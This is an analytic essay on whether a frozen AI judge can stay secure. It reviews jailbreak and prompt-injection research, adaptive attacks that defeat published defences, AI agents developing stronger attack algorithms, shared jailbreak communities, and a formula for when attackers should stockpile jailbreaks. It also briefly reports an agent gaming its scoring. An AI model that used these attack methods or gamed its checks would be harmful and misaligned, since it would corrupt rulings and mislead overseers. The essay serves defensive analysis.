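In the experiments on repeated attempts, the ten-thousandth attempt was no better aimed than the first. Real attackers learn, which raises *p*. If the litigant's chance per attempt starts at 0.001 and doubles every ten years, the chance of at least one success in 600 monthly attempts is 98 per cent instead of 45. The yearly chance also rises, from 1.2 per cent in the first decade to about 18 per cent in the last. The argument against freezing depends on this kind of rising risk. However, the doubling is invented, so this example doesn't show whether attackers actually get better at defeating an unchanged model.

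The most systematic evidence comes from *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025). (Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its faults.) Panfilov and colleagues used language models to jailbreak other language models, in more than 600 pairings of attacker and target. The attackers used four methods that imitate human persuasion and trickery, with up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests. Before the tests, the researchers removed the attackers' tendency to refuse, so that refusals wouldn't distort the results. They measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

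More capable models were better attackers and, for the most part, harder targets. What mattered most was the gap between the two. To measure it, Panfilov and colleagues converted each exam score *s*, written as a fraction, to logit(*s*) = log(*s*/(1 − *s*)), which spreads out differences near 0 and 1. The gap δ is the attacker's logit minus the target's. Across the targets that fitted the pattern, the typical relation was

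logit(ASR) = 1.73δ − 0.79.

Suppose a court freezes a judge that scores 80 per cent on the exam. The relation gives these success rates for successive generations of attackers:

| Attacker's exam score | Gap δ | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.98 | 8% |
| 80% | 0 | 31% |
| 90% | 0.81 | 65% |
| 95% | 1.56 | 87% |

The judge is the same in every row. A test by the best attackers of the founding year might produce the figure in the first or second row, but the judge would face the attackers in the later rows for the rest of its term. Panfilov and colleagues similarly advise developers to retest models already in use whenever a much stronger open-weight model comes out. They also expect human testers to become less effective against future models, because the models will improve while the testers' skill stays the same. With a frozen judge, the attackers improve and the court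 falls behind.

The figures in the table are only illustrative, because the best attacker in the study scored about 62 per cent on the exam. The study included attackers that were much stronger than their targets, but those targets were weak models. An exam score is also a crude measure of skill at jailbreaking. Attackers' success correlated more closely with scores on the social science parts of the exam than on the science and technology parts. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that persuasion matters, although a correlation can't establish that. If they are right, an AI judge is hard to defend, because a court needs a judge that good arguments can persuade.

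Four early Llama models are the best evidence in the founders' favour. They resisted attackers far more capable than they were, and Panfilov and colleagues conclude that heavy safety training can extend the useful life of a system. Part of the explanation may be that the Llama 2 models refused too many requests, including some harmless ones, which a court couldn't accept from a judge that has to rule on every case. Another of the four, Llama 3 8B, appears to have been trained against attacks, but random variations broke it on every request in the Best-of-N experiments, so resistance to one kind of attack doesn't guarantee resistance to another.

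Freezing a model also gives up an advantage that developers get by releasing new ones. Some researchers train a model to jailbreak one specific target, but Panfilov and colleagues note that these attack models often do poorly against newer targets. An attacker who spends years training one against a frozen judge doesn't have to start again, because the judge doesn't change.

Newer models can also be much better defended. OpenAI reports that its Astra model refuses 91.5 per cent of requests in the company's own tests of jailbreaks for hacking, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. An institution that had frozen GPT-5.6 Sol would have missed that improvement.

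### Why a robustness score expires

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) directly tests how well published robustness scores hold up when attackers change their methods. It covers 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. Those evaluations had mostly used fixed lists of known attacks, or general-purpose attack programs that nobody had adjusted to the defence in question.

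Nasr and colleagues instead used attackers that adapt. Each attacker proposes some inputs, tests them and uses the most promising ones to produce the next batch. In some experiments a language model suggested changes to the inputs, and in others the researchers trained a language model by rewarding it for attacks that worked. More than 500 people also took part in an online competition to beat some of the defences by hand.

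Most of the defences failed more than 90 per cent of the time:

| Type of defence | Examples | Result against attackers who adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95%, from as low as 1% with a fixed list |
| Training on known attacks | Meta-SecAlign | 96%, from 2% with a fixed list |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
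| A separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| A separate filter | PIGuard | 71% |
| A check that relies on a secret | MELON | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |

In the Best-of-N experiments, 10,000 random variations broke Circuit Breakers, a method of training a model to interrupt its own harmful answers, on 52 per cent of requests. The attacker trained by Nasr and colleagues broke it on 100 per cent. The two experiments differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't show exactly how much learning helps, but it suggests that counting attempts alone can badly underestimate an attacker who learns.

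On a selection of the tests, the human participants as a group succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time. This doesn't contradict the forecast that human testers will lose ground, because the models were from 2025 and the result combines the efforts of hundreds of people. A charter court would also face attempts by many people, and only one litigant would have to find a winning pleading.

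Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they were testing whether the defences could be broken, not how much effort it would take. Some attackers could also see a filter's confidence in its decision, which a court would not reveal. The founders therefore can't use the high success rates to estimate how long a sealed judge would last when each attempt takes weeks and costs a fee. The results do show that a near-zero attack success rate on a fixed list of attacks is poor evidence of how a defence will perform against an attack designed for it.

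A robustness score, ASR(*w*, *A*, *N*), depends on the weights *w*, the attacker's methods *A* and the number of attempts *N*. Freezing the model fixes only *w*. A certificate from the day of the freeze records the score for the testers' methods and number of attempts. By year ten, attackers' methods and number of attempts will differ from those, so the founders can't assume the score still holds, however carefully they measured it.

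The court can measure the score again, and freezing the model makes any change easier to explain. Because the weights are the same, the change must come from the attacks, the filters or the test itself. A bad result would show that the judge had become easier to attack, but under a strict freeze the court couldn't retrain it.

### Automated attackers

People have written most attack programs so far, but AI systems can now improve them. *Claudini* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI coding agents worked on attack algorithms with little human help. The agents wrote programs that search for jailbreaks rather than writing the jailbreaks themselves. An agent received more than 30 existing methods, their past results and a program for scoring new ones with a fixed amount of computation. It then proposed a change, ran it, studied the result and tried again, typically for about 100 rounds.

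One target was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight model that other systems use as a filter to classify messages as safe or unsafe. On 40 requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the best existing method got past the filter 48 per cent of the time. The agents' best method got past it 80 per cent of the time, although the agents had developed it on a single request. A second, independent run produced a quite different method that reached 75 per cent.

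The other main target was a version of Meta-SecAlign with 70 billion weights. The attacker had to make the model print a fixed word instead of doing what its user had asked. The best earlier automated methods succeeded 82 per cent of the time, even after a standard program had tuned their settings, while the agents' best methods succeeded every time. The weights, the test and the computing budget were the same in both cases, so the gain against this fixed target came from the search method. The agents had also developed these methods on smaller, unrelated models, so attackers could do much of this development without leaving any trace in the target's logs.

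The agents in *Claudini* mostly combined and adjusted published ideas, and they did much worse without the library of earlier methods, so the paper isn't evidence of a sudden leap. In one run, an agent ran out of real improvements and began to game the scoring, which raised its score during development but didn't help against new requests. The more important limit for the charter court is that the resulting programs need access to the target's internal calculations, so they can be used against a judge only if its weights are public or stolen.

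The latest sign of progress in hacking comes from AISI's tests of whether models can break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a network with a reviewed security design and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The two newer models succeeded in every run they completed, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra finished all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra finished 11 before an unrelated technical fault stopped the last one, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). As recently as April, AISI had reported the first success by any model on a much easier simulation, of a small and weakly defended network.

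The conditions favoured the attackers. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Twelve successes in twelve runs is a small sample, consistent with a true success rate as low as about 78 per cent. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing.

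The test targeted a network rather than a model, so it does not measure how easily someone could jailbreak a frozen judge. It does show how quickly an unchanged defence can go from unbeaten to consistently beaten when better attackers arrive. It also matters to a court with a sealed judge because an attacker who breaks into the court's network may be able to steal the judge's weights and use methods like those in *Claudini* on them.

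*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the AISI results by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments. A charter court could follow that advice for its network, and if necessary replace every machine and password, without changing the judge's weights.

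## How attacks are stored, shared and saved for later

Finding an attack can take skill and time, but reusing it takes little of either. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that testers needed about five hours to get past safeguards against biological misuse, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. If the attack they found is a piece of text, the next person can paste it in within seconds.

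When a model's maker keeps repairing it, old attacks stop working and the number of usable ones stays limited. Suppose attackers find four new attacks on the charter judge every year. If the court's repairs disable half of the existing attacks each year, the attackers never have more than eight, but without repairs they have 200 by year fifty. These numbers are invented, and attackers would reach 200 only if they kept finding new weaknesses. A large stock is useful because attacks differ in which rulings they can obtain and which filters they get past. A litigant in year fifty could also use a stored attack without knowing how to build one.

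Identical copies make each discovery more valuable. If twenty other cities install copies of the judge, an attack that works in one city can work in all 21 on the same day. Attackers have a harder time with models that differ from one another. Researchers use the word transfer for an attack's success on a model other than the one it was developed on. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreakRadar*, developed jailbreaks on Vicuna, a small open-weight model, and tried them on eight others. One method succeeded on 98 per cent of forbidden questions on Vicuna but averaged 55 per cent on the other models. Another fell from 87 to 35 per cent, which was worse than asking with no jailbreak at all. (The models answered 40 per cent of the plain questions, because the list included subjects they seldom refuse, such as political campaigning.)

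The 21 cities would therefore gain some protection by training their judges separately. But they couldn't rely on it, because the strongest method still succeeded 99 per cent of the time when Chu and colleagues tried its Vicuna jailbreaks on GPT-3.5.

### What people shared, and how long it worked

People began sharing jailbreaks online within weeks of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. For *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts shared over the following year on Reddit, the chat platform Discord and prompt-sharing websites, and in public datasets. Users of those sites had marked 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. Of the 803 accounts that posted a jailbreak, 79 per cent did so only once, but 28 kept refining jailbreaks for more than 100 days. The most active account posted 36 jailbreaks over 250 days.

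Shen and colleagues sorted the jailbreaks into 131 families with similar wording, which they call communities. About nine in ten were small. On average, a small family came from two accounts and lasted 42 days, while a large one came from 24 accounts and lasted 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that people spread and adapt the jailbreaks that work and soon drop the others. If so, a newcomer finds jailbreaks that others have already tested. Five of the jailbreaks succeeded about 95 per cent of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days.

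The figure of 208 days probably understates how long people would keep using an attack that never stopped working, because the study covered only a year and OpenAI was changing its models at the time. Shen and colleagues measured the effect of those changes by trying 55 jailbreaks from the largest families on three snapshots of GPT-3.5:

| Snapshot | Plain forbidden questions | Average jailbreak | Best jailbreak |
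|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41% | 69% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41% | 67% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 42% | 10% | 48% |

The June update had almost no effect on the collected jailbreaks, but the November update disabled most of them. The November snapshot didn't answer even a harmless sum when it was wrapped in one of the disabled jailbreaks, so Shen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that recognised the jailbreaks themselves. The safeguard could have been a filter rather than a change to the weights. The old jailbreaks were still useful as starting points, since small random changes to their wording raised the best success rate from 48 to 86 per cent.

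Chu and colleagues later came closer to comparing a frozen model with a changing one. Every two weeks from January to August 2024, they repeated 12 kinds of attack on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI switched GPT-3.5 to a new snapshot in February, but GPT-4 stayed on its June 2023 snapshot throughout. After the switch, 11 of the 12 attacks on GPT-3.5 became less successful, and the ready-made jailbreaks from the internet largely stopped working. Three automated methods, which produce new jailbreaks for the model they are attacking, kept more of their effectiveness. On GPT-4, success rates stayed roughly level, with minor declines for two attacks.

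This small experiment tested one update to one model, and Chu and colleagues suspect that OpenAI made minor changes even to the fixed snapshot. But the results fit the premise that attacks on a frozen model keep working. They also suggest that an update weakens attackers' stored jailbreaks more than their ability to find new ones.

### A new version is not a patch

The June 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 had new weights but kept nearly all the old weaknesses. The same thing still happens with much more capable models. In their May 2026 test of DeepSeek V4-Pro, Struppek and colleagues reused, unchanged, a jailbreak that someone had shared on social media for the model's predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked on every harmful request they tried, in fields from chemical weapons to terrorism. Two attacks they developed themselves each worked on 99.6 per cent of requests. The jailbroken model also kept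 nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

DeepSeek had trained a new model, but nobody had repaired the known weakness, or an attempted repair had failed. Replacing a model doesn't by itself stop old attacks from working. This weakens one objection to freezing, because a city that trained a new judge every ten years could accept the risk of drift each time and still inherit the old judge's weaknesses. The fair comparison is between a frozen judge and one that somebody repairs. A city that replaces its judge could keep an archive of known attacks and try them all, with some rewording, on each new candidate, though the archive wouldn't include attacks that people had kept secret.

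Many of the attacks in public circulation are much weaker than the DeepSeek one. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) examined hostile instructions planted in ordinary web pages. The instructions worked in 4.2 per cent of trials on small models and 0.6 per cent on closed-source ones. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) found that real users' jailbreaks were not much more complex than normal conversations and were not getting more complex over time. It disputes the common view of an escalating arms race and concludes that AI assistants are becoming safer.

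The founders of the charter court can take only limited comfort from the weakness of public attacks, because a frozen judge stops improving and ordinary users can copy sophisticated attacks from experts. Public attacks may be weak because most people can't write better ones, but those who can may be keeping their best attacks to themselves.

### When it pays to wait

The 2026 essay *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* uses a simple model to work out when an attacker should save a jailbreak for later. Using a jailbreak makes it easier for the AI provider to discover and block it. But AI models are becoming more capable, so the same jailbreak could be worth more on a later model if it still works.

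Let Δ be the number of months the attacker waits. The jailbreak has a half-life of *h* months, meaning that its chance of still working halves every *h* months. After Δ months this chance is 2^(−Δ/*h*). The capability of AI models doubles every τ months, and the essay assumes that each doubling adds the same amount to the value of a working jailbreak. If using it today is worth 1, using it after Δ months is worth 1 + Δ/τ. The expected value of waiting is the chance that the jailbreak works multiplied by what it is then worth:

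*U*(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/*h*) × (1 + Δ/τ).

The best time to use the jailbreak is when *U* stops rising, which is where its derivative is zero. The derivative is

*U*′(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/*h*) × [1/τ − (ln 2/*h*)(1 + Δ/τ)].

The part outside the square brackets is never zero, so the part inside must be. Multiplying it by τ*h*/ln 2 and rearranging gives Δ = *h*/ln 2 − τ. If this is negative, the attacker should use the jailbreak at once, so the best delay is

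Δ\* = max(0, *h*/ln 2 − τ).

The term *h*/ln 2 is the average lifetime of a jailbreak with half-life *h*, so the attacker should wait for that lifetime minus one doubling time.

The essay sets τ to 4.3 months, roughly the time it takes for the length of tasks that AI models can complete to double, according to the evaluation group METR. If the jailbreak has a half-life of 12 months, the best delay is 17.3 − 4.3, or about 13 months. By then the jailbreak has a 47 per cent chance of still working, but it is worth four times as much if it does. The expected value is 1.9 times that of using it immediately. With the same τ, waiting gives a higher expected value than immediate use for any jailbreak with a half-life longer than about three months.

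The exact number of months depends heavily on how the jailbreak's value grows, and the essay acknowledges that growth could be slower or faster than it assumes. If the value doubled each time capability doubled, and the jailbreak's half-life was longer than τ, the expected value would rise forever and the attacker would never use the jailbreak. The essay also assumes that defenders respond to the attacks they discover, which DeepSeek apparently did not. It offers no direct evidence that anyone is stockpiling jailbreaks, but describes it as reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are. If they are, tests that rely on known attacks make today's safeguards look stronger than they are.

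### Saving an attack on a frozen judge

Under a strict freeze, an attack on the weights doesn't decay, so *h* in the formula is infinite and the chance that the attack still works stays at 100 per cent. The judge's capability is fixed too, so the attacker gains nothing by waiting for a smarter model. The attack becomes more valuable only if the city gives the judge more authority.

Suppose the judge starts with disputes over rental deposits and handles them well, and by year twenty the city lets it approve the clearance of whole districts. An attack that could once win someone a deposit can now get a developer approval to clear several streets. An attacker who found it in year one loses out by waiting only if a rival uses it first or the court changes its filters.

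An attacker has a reason to save an attack only if the court might respond to its use by blocking it, reversing the ruling or taking cases away from the judge. If the court could do nothing, using the attack in year one wouldn't stop it from working in year twenty, so the attacker could win both the deposit case and the district case. A court that can't respond should therefore expect repeated attacks from early on, while one that can respond may see none for years and then face an attack when the most is at stake.

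The same formula shows how the court's filters affect when to attack. Suppose the value of the biggest case before the judge grows by its original amount every ten years, so τ is ten years. If filter changes give a secret attack a half-life of 20 years, the best delay is 28.9 − 10, or about 19 years. If faster filter improvements cut the half-life to five years, the formula gives 7.2 − 10, which is negative, so the attacker should strike at once. Frequent filter changes can therefore lead attackers to strike earlier, while the judge decides only small cases and the court can learn about its weaknesses with little harm.

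A long period without visible attacks is weak evidence that the judge is safe. The city might expand the judge's powers because nobody has beaten it in fifteen years, giving a patient attacker the opportunity they were waiting for. Such an attacker would have to be able to plan over decades, which is more likely for a government or a large property company than for a single litigant. The city could make waiting less attractive by limiting what any one ruling can do.

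### How long secret software flaws last

Attackers collected secret flaws in ordinary software long before they collected jailbreaks. A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw for which nobody has publicly released a fix, and an exploit is a program that takes advantage of a flaw. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study for the RAND research organisation, Ablon and Bogart (2017) examined 207 exploits from a private group's records for 2002 to 2016. They could use 127 of these to estimate a flaw's lifetime, from the day the group found it to the day it became public.

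The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average. A quarter lasted less than about a year and a half, and another quarter more than nine and a half years. After finding a flaw, the group typically needed only 22 days to build a working exploit. If a jailbreak had the same average lifetime and AI capability kept doubling every 4.3 months, the best choice under the waiting formula would be to save it for about six and a half years.

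Even these lifetimes understate how long attacks on a frozen model could last. Thirteen of the exploits targeted software that its makers no longer maintained, so the flaws would never be patched. Ablon and Bogart call these flaws immortal and left them out of the estimate because the statistical method assumes that every lifetime ends. They also left out 21 exploits that had stopped working on current software because programmers had revised the code without noticing the flaw. Those exploits could still work on older versions.

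The exploit developers whom Ablon and Bogart interviewed said that most of their exploits died from routine changes to the code, and fewer because someone else found the flaw. A frozen model's weights don't change, so attacks on it don't die this way. Ablon and Bogart also count an exploit as dead once it is public, and the maker of maintained software can then patch the flaw. But a frozen judge stays the same after an attack on it is published, so the attack still works and more people can use it.

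The study also estimated that outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.7 per cent of the flaws in a stockpile in a typical year, and 40 per cent over the full 14 years. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the dataset is small and may be unusual. It adds that the study measured how often flaws became public, while critics of stockpiling worry more about rivals who find the same flaws and keep them secret.

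### Whether secrecy and rivalry protect the court

Attackers can share what they find, which is part of the argument against freezing a model, but those with the best attacks may not want to. Shen and colleagues found that one family of jailbreaks took 109 days to spread from Discord to prompt-sharing websites, compared with the usual 23, and 142 days to reach Reddit. The slow spread may have been deliberate, because Discord users had asked each other not to post these jailbreaks publicly, to avoid detection. Ablon and Bogart report that buyers of software exploits generally demand exclusive use. One group of developers estimated that half of its exploits were unused.

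Secrecy reduces the number of people who can use an attack, but a delay of a few months matters little over fifty years. If the yearly rediscovery rate of 5.7 per cent applied to the charter judge, the chance that someone else would find and publish a given attack within fifty years would be 1 − 0.943⁵⁰, or 95 per cent. Extrapolating from the 14-year figure gives 84 per cent. Both estimates are rough, because rediscovery may work differently for language models than for software.

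Rivalry between attackers gives the court some protection against those who wait, because a rival may publish or use a saved attack first and alert the court. At 5.7 per cent a year, this risk alone gives a secret attack a half-life of about 12 years. If the value of the biggest case again grows by its original amount every ten years, the attacker does best to wait about seven years. Without rivals or filter changes, the attacker could wait until the end of the charter. Competition could therefore expose weaknesses earlier, though it wouldn't repair them.

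A court's procedures also spread attacks, whether or not the attackers want to share them. *What Victims Take Away* (2026) studied Tensor Trust, an online game in which players write instructions to protect an AI-guarded account and try to break into other people's. Players could see the attacks made against them, and were especially likely to reuse those that had succeeded and much less likely to reuse near misses. Of all successful break-ins, 23.2 per cent used a text that the player had received from an attacker before first using it.

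Something similar could happen in the charter court, which has to give each side a copy of the other's pleadings. A tenant who loses a home to an adversarial pleading then has a working attack and a motive to use it. In Tensor Trust, players changed their defences after a break-in, and attacks of the same kind then succeeded less often. The charter court's judge is frozen, so the court could change only the safeguards around it. The court could instead keep suspicious pleadings secret, but then the tenant couldn't see what had defeated the case or show on appeal that it was an attack.

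## Whether the weaknesses of a fixed system run out

The number of known attacks on a frozen judge grows only while attackers keep finding new weaknesses, and those weaknesses may eventually run out. Engineers often trust old, stable software more than new software because years of use have already exposed its worst faults. If the same were true of a frozen judge, the court might have serious trouble in the first decade and little in the next four.

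### How software ages

The best-known evidence comes from OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long put security first. In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) collected the security flaws that people reported in the seven and a half years after version 2.3 came out in May 1998. They searched old source code to find out when each flaw had entered the system. Of the 140 flaws, 87 were already present in version 2.3. People reported 58 of these old flaws in the first half of the period and 28 in the second (the count by halves leaves one out). Ozment and Schechter fitted a statistical model to the dates and estimated that the rate fell from about one report every 20 days at the start to one every 42 days at the end, and that people had found about two thirds of the old flaws by then.

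*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the study to 22 years and 263 flaws, and added 1,630 flaws in the web browser Firefox. Both programs became more secure with time, although newer code was not necessarily better than older code. Rescorla's earlier paper, *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. Its data were broader but less precise, and could not rule out that flaws are found at a constant rate over long periods.

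These studies count reports, and nobody knows how much effort went into each one. Ozment and Schechter note that they could not measure how many people were looking for flaws or how skilled they were, so part of the decline might be due to people losing interest. But attackers are unlikely to lose interest in a court whose rulings become more valuable. The counts also leave out flaws that people found and kept secret.

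An initial period without reported flaws is also weak evidence that a system is secure. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) examined 700 releases of 38 popular software products. The median release went 110 days before anyone publicly reported an exploitable flaw. In 62 per cent of releases, the wait for the first flaw was longer than the wait between the first and the second, the opposite of what one would expect if the easiest flaws were found first. Clark and colleagues call the initial wait a honeymoon and think it depends mainly on how familiar attackers are with the system, though they leave the exact cause to later work. Of the first flaws found in a release, 77 per cent also affected earlier releases, where they had gone unnoticed, sometimes for years. A frozen judge would have only one honeymoon, and attackers could keep studying the same system for the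 rest of its term.

The slow decline in OpenBSD's flaws also has a mathematical explanation. Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999), in *Murphy’s law, the fitness of evolving species*, consider a large program that starts with *N*₀ bugs. Testers run random tests, one after another, and fix the bug behind every failure. A bug that affects a share ε of all inputs survives *t* tests with probability *e*^(−ε*t*). If every bug had the same ε, failures would therefore die away exponentially. In real large systems they die away much more slowly, and the chance that test number *t* fails is roughly

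*E*(*t*) ≈ *k*/*t*,

where *k* is a constant. The reason is the same mixture of easy and hard cases that gives repeated jailbreaking its power law. Testing soon removes the bugs that cause trouble often, and after *t* tests most of the remaining failures come from bugs that affect about one input in *t*.

The failure rate *E*(*t*) can't stay above a curve of this shape. It only falls, so *t* × *E*(*t*) is at most the expected number of failures by time *t*. Testers fix each bug the first time it causes a failure, so that number is at most *N*₀, the initial number of bugs, and *E*(*t*) is at most *N*₀/*t*. In practice, a team that wants a program to run for 10,000 hours between failures has to test it for at least about 10,000 hours.

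Brady and colleagues add that the result holds only for inputs like the ones in the tests. In their experience, when a team thinks it has finished testing a program and gives it to another tester, that person often finds several important bugs quite quickly. The founders of the charter court could not sample in advance the pleadings that litigants would bring to their judge over fifty years.

### Discovery without repair

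In all of this research, someone repaired the flaws. When OpenBSD's developers learned of a flaw, they fixed it, so the current version had one fewer. An untouched copy of version 2.3 still running in late 2005 would have had all 87 of the old flaws. Their discovery would have made that copy more dangerous to run, because by then anyone could have read about them.

Under the *k*/*t* law, the rate at which people discover flaws and the rate at which the judge fails can diverge widely. Suppose that in year *t* of the charter, people find new flaws in the judge at a rate of 10/*t* a year. That rate falls from ten a year when *t* is 1 to one every five years when *t* is 50, and people find 10 × ln 50, or about 39, flaws in between. If the court repairs each flaw, the judge's failure rate falls fifty-fold. If the judge is frozen, discoveries could slow just as much, but all 39 attacks still work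 in year fifty and the judge fails on ordinary pleadings as often as it did at the start.

The argument against freezing therefore does not need the premise that weaknesses never run out. Discoveries can nearly stop while the danger from known attacks remains at its peak. A slowdown would still help the court in one respect, because a filter can more easily block a list of attacks that has almost stopped growing.

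Unsupported operating systems show the same pattern. Microsoft stopped issuing routine security updates for Windows XP in 2014. The copies that people kept running gained no new flaws after that, but more of their existing flaws became known. Newer versions can speed up this discovery because they share code with the old ones. Clark and colleagues found that 61 per cent of the flaws in Windows Vista came from earlier versions of Windows. When a maker repairs a shared flaw in its current product, attackers can study the repair and then exploit the flaw in the unsupported version. A frozen judge could have the same problem if its developer kept selling related models, since people looking for weaknesses in those models might find some that the judge shares.

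### Why some ciphers last

Some fixed designs have stayed strong under decades of public attack. AES, a cipher that protects much of the world's data, has not changed since the US government adopted it in 2001, and nobody has published a practical attack on the full cipher. AES scrambles data in repeated rounds, and the version with a 128-bit key uses ten. In 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview sped up an existing attack on a version cut down to seven rounds, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. The result does not threaten any system in use, but it helps cryptographers estimate the safety margin that the remaining three rounds provide. Nobody can measure such a margin for a language model.

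Such work is possible for a cipher because cryptographers can define exactly what counts as breaking it, for example recovering the key with less computation than trying every key. The design is also small enough for a person to learn completely, and its designers can explain why they chose each step. A language model, by contrast, may have a trillion weights, and nobody chose any of them individually.

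A cipher also keeps its secret key separate from its fixed algorithm. If a thief steals the key, the owner can pick a new one and keep the same cipher. The charter judge has no equivalent of a key, so once somebody knows an adversarial pleading that works, the court can't restore the judge's security by changing one small secret.

Ciphers also go through severe selection before anyone relies on them. HAWK, a method for signing digital documents, was a candidate for a NIST standard when Claude Mythos Preview found an improved attack on it in about 60 hours of work. Anthropic shared the attack with HAWK's designers in June 2026 and later announced it on NIST's public mailing list. HAWK had not yet become a standard, so nobody had to replace it in working systems. The ciphers with long records of safety survived contests in which many others failed, but a city that trains one AI judge and freezes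 it has not put that judge through such a contest.

A system that has survived long study can still have undiscovered weaknesses. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies do not consider them an immediate threat to the public and will not publish their methods. This is close to what we would expect if the argument against freezing is right. The designs had not changed, and many skilled people had studied them, but a new kind of attacker found weaknesses that the others had missed.

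The remedy is to switch to standards that rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. NIST had already published such standards, and Anthropic and OpenAI have moved up the switch in their own systems by several years, to the first half of 2027. A city could prepare similarly by training a second judge on different principles and keeping it in reserve. But under a strict freeze the city could never use it, and the founders would have to trust that the second judge interpreted the charter as the first one did.

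### Proofs about programs, and what a charter lacks

A mathematical proof can rule out a kind of failure. In a machine-checkable proof, a simple trusted program verifies every step. Such a proof could show, for example, that a piece of software never crashes with a memory error, whatever input it receives.

Such a proof covers inputs that nobody has tried, including any that an attacker might think of fifty years later. If the proof holds and the hardware behaves as the proof assumes, the owners can freeze the software without worrying about that kind of failure. But writing the proof can take experts years. Verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took about 20 person-years.

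A proof guarantees only the statement it proves. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), which discusses proofs in cryptography, warns that they are "highly sensitive to how you've formulated the theorem statement" and that checking the statement often requires human experts. A statement about memory errors is fairly easy to write because it concerns only which parts of the computer's memory a program reads and changes, and a logician can define that in terms of the machine alone.

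"Rules faithfully under the charter" has no such definition. To prove that the judge never orders the clearance of a home without compensation, the founders would need a formula that takes any pleading and its exhibits and returns whether the building is a home. Deciding that is a large part of the judge's job. If the formula was always right, the founders could use it in place of the judge, but if it was sometimes wrong, a judge proven to agree with it would be wrong in the same cases.

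Parts of the charter are easier to specify. A short program could block any clearance order that lacks a payment record, and the founders could prove that the program always does this. But the proof would not show that the payment was fair or that the judge had correctly identified the people who lived in the building.

### Certificates for neural networks

Researchers can prove some properties of neural networks without defining the right answer. The usual approach, certified robustness, proves that small changes to an input will not change the output. For a picture *x* and a classifier *f*, a certificate of radius *r* guarantees that *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every picture *x*′ within distance *r* of *x*.

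One way to get a certificate is to add random noise to the picture many times, classify each noisy copy, and return the most common answer. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the most common answer comes up with probability *p*, which is more than a half. Then the answer can't change within the radius

*r* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*),

where Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share *p* of the curve to its left. If σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. (In practice *p* is an estimate from samples, so the guarantee holds with very high confidence and falls just short of certainty.)

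A radius of 1.16 is small. Suppose the picture is 224 pixels wide and 224 high, with three colour values per pixel, each between 0 and 1. An attacker who spreads a change of 1.16 evenly over the picture can alter each value by only 0.003, which is less than one step on the usual 256-step scale. Turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of √3, or about 1.73, so the certificate does not cover it.

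A pleading is harder still, because no simple measure of distance between texts matches differences in meaning. Adding the word "not" is a small change that may rightly reverse a ruling, while a litigant can rewrite every sentence of a pleading and still make the same case. A certificate for small changes would protect the judge against misspellings and random characters, like those in the Best-of-N experiments, if the changes were few enough, but it would not protect against a new argument. It also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so if the judge misreads a pleading and gives the wrong answer, the certificate would guarantee the same wrong answer for every slightly altered version.

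### Go programs with superhuman skill

The game of Go helps separate the two advantages of a cipher, because Go programs have only one of them. The rules settle who has won, so failure is precisely defined. But the strongest Go programs are large neural networks whose learned design nobody fully understands. If a precise definition of failure were enough, these programs should be about as easy to secure as any neural network could be.

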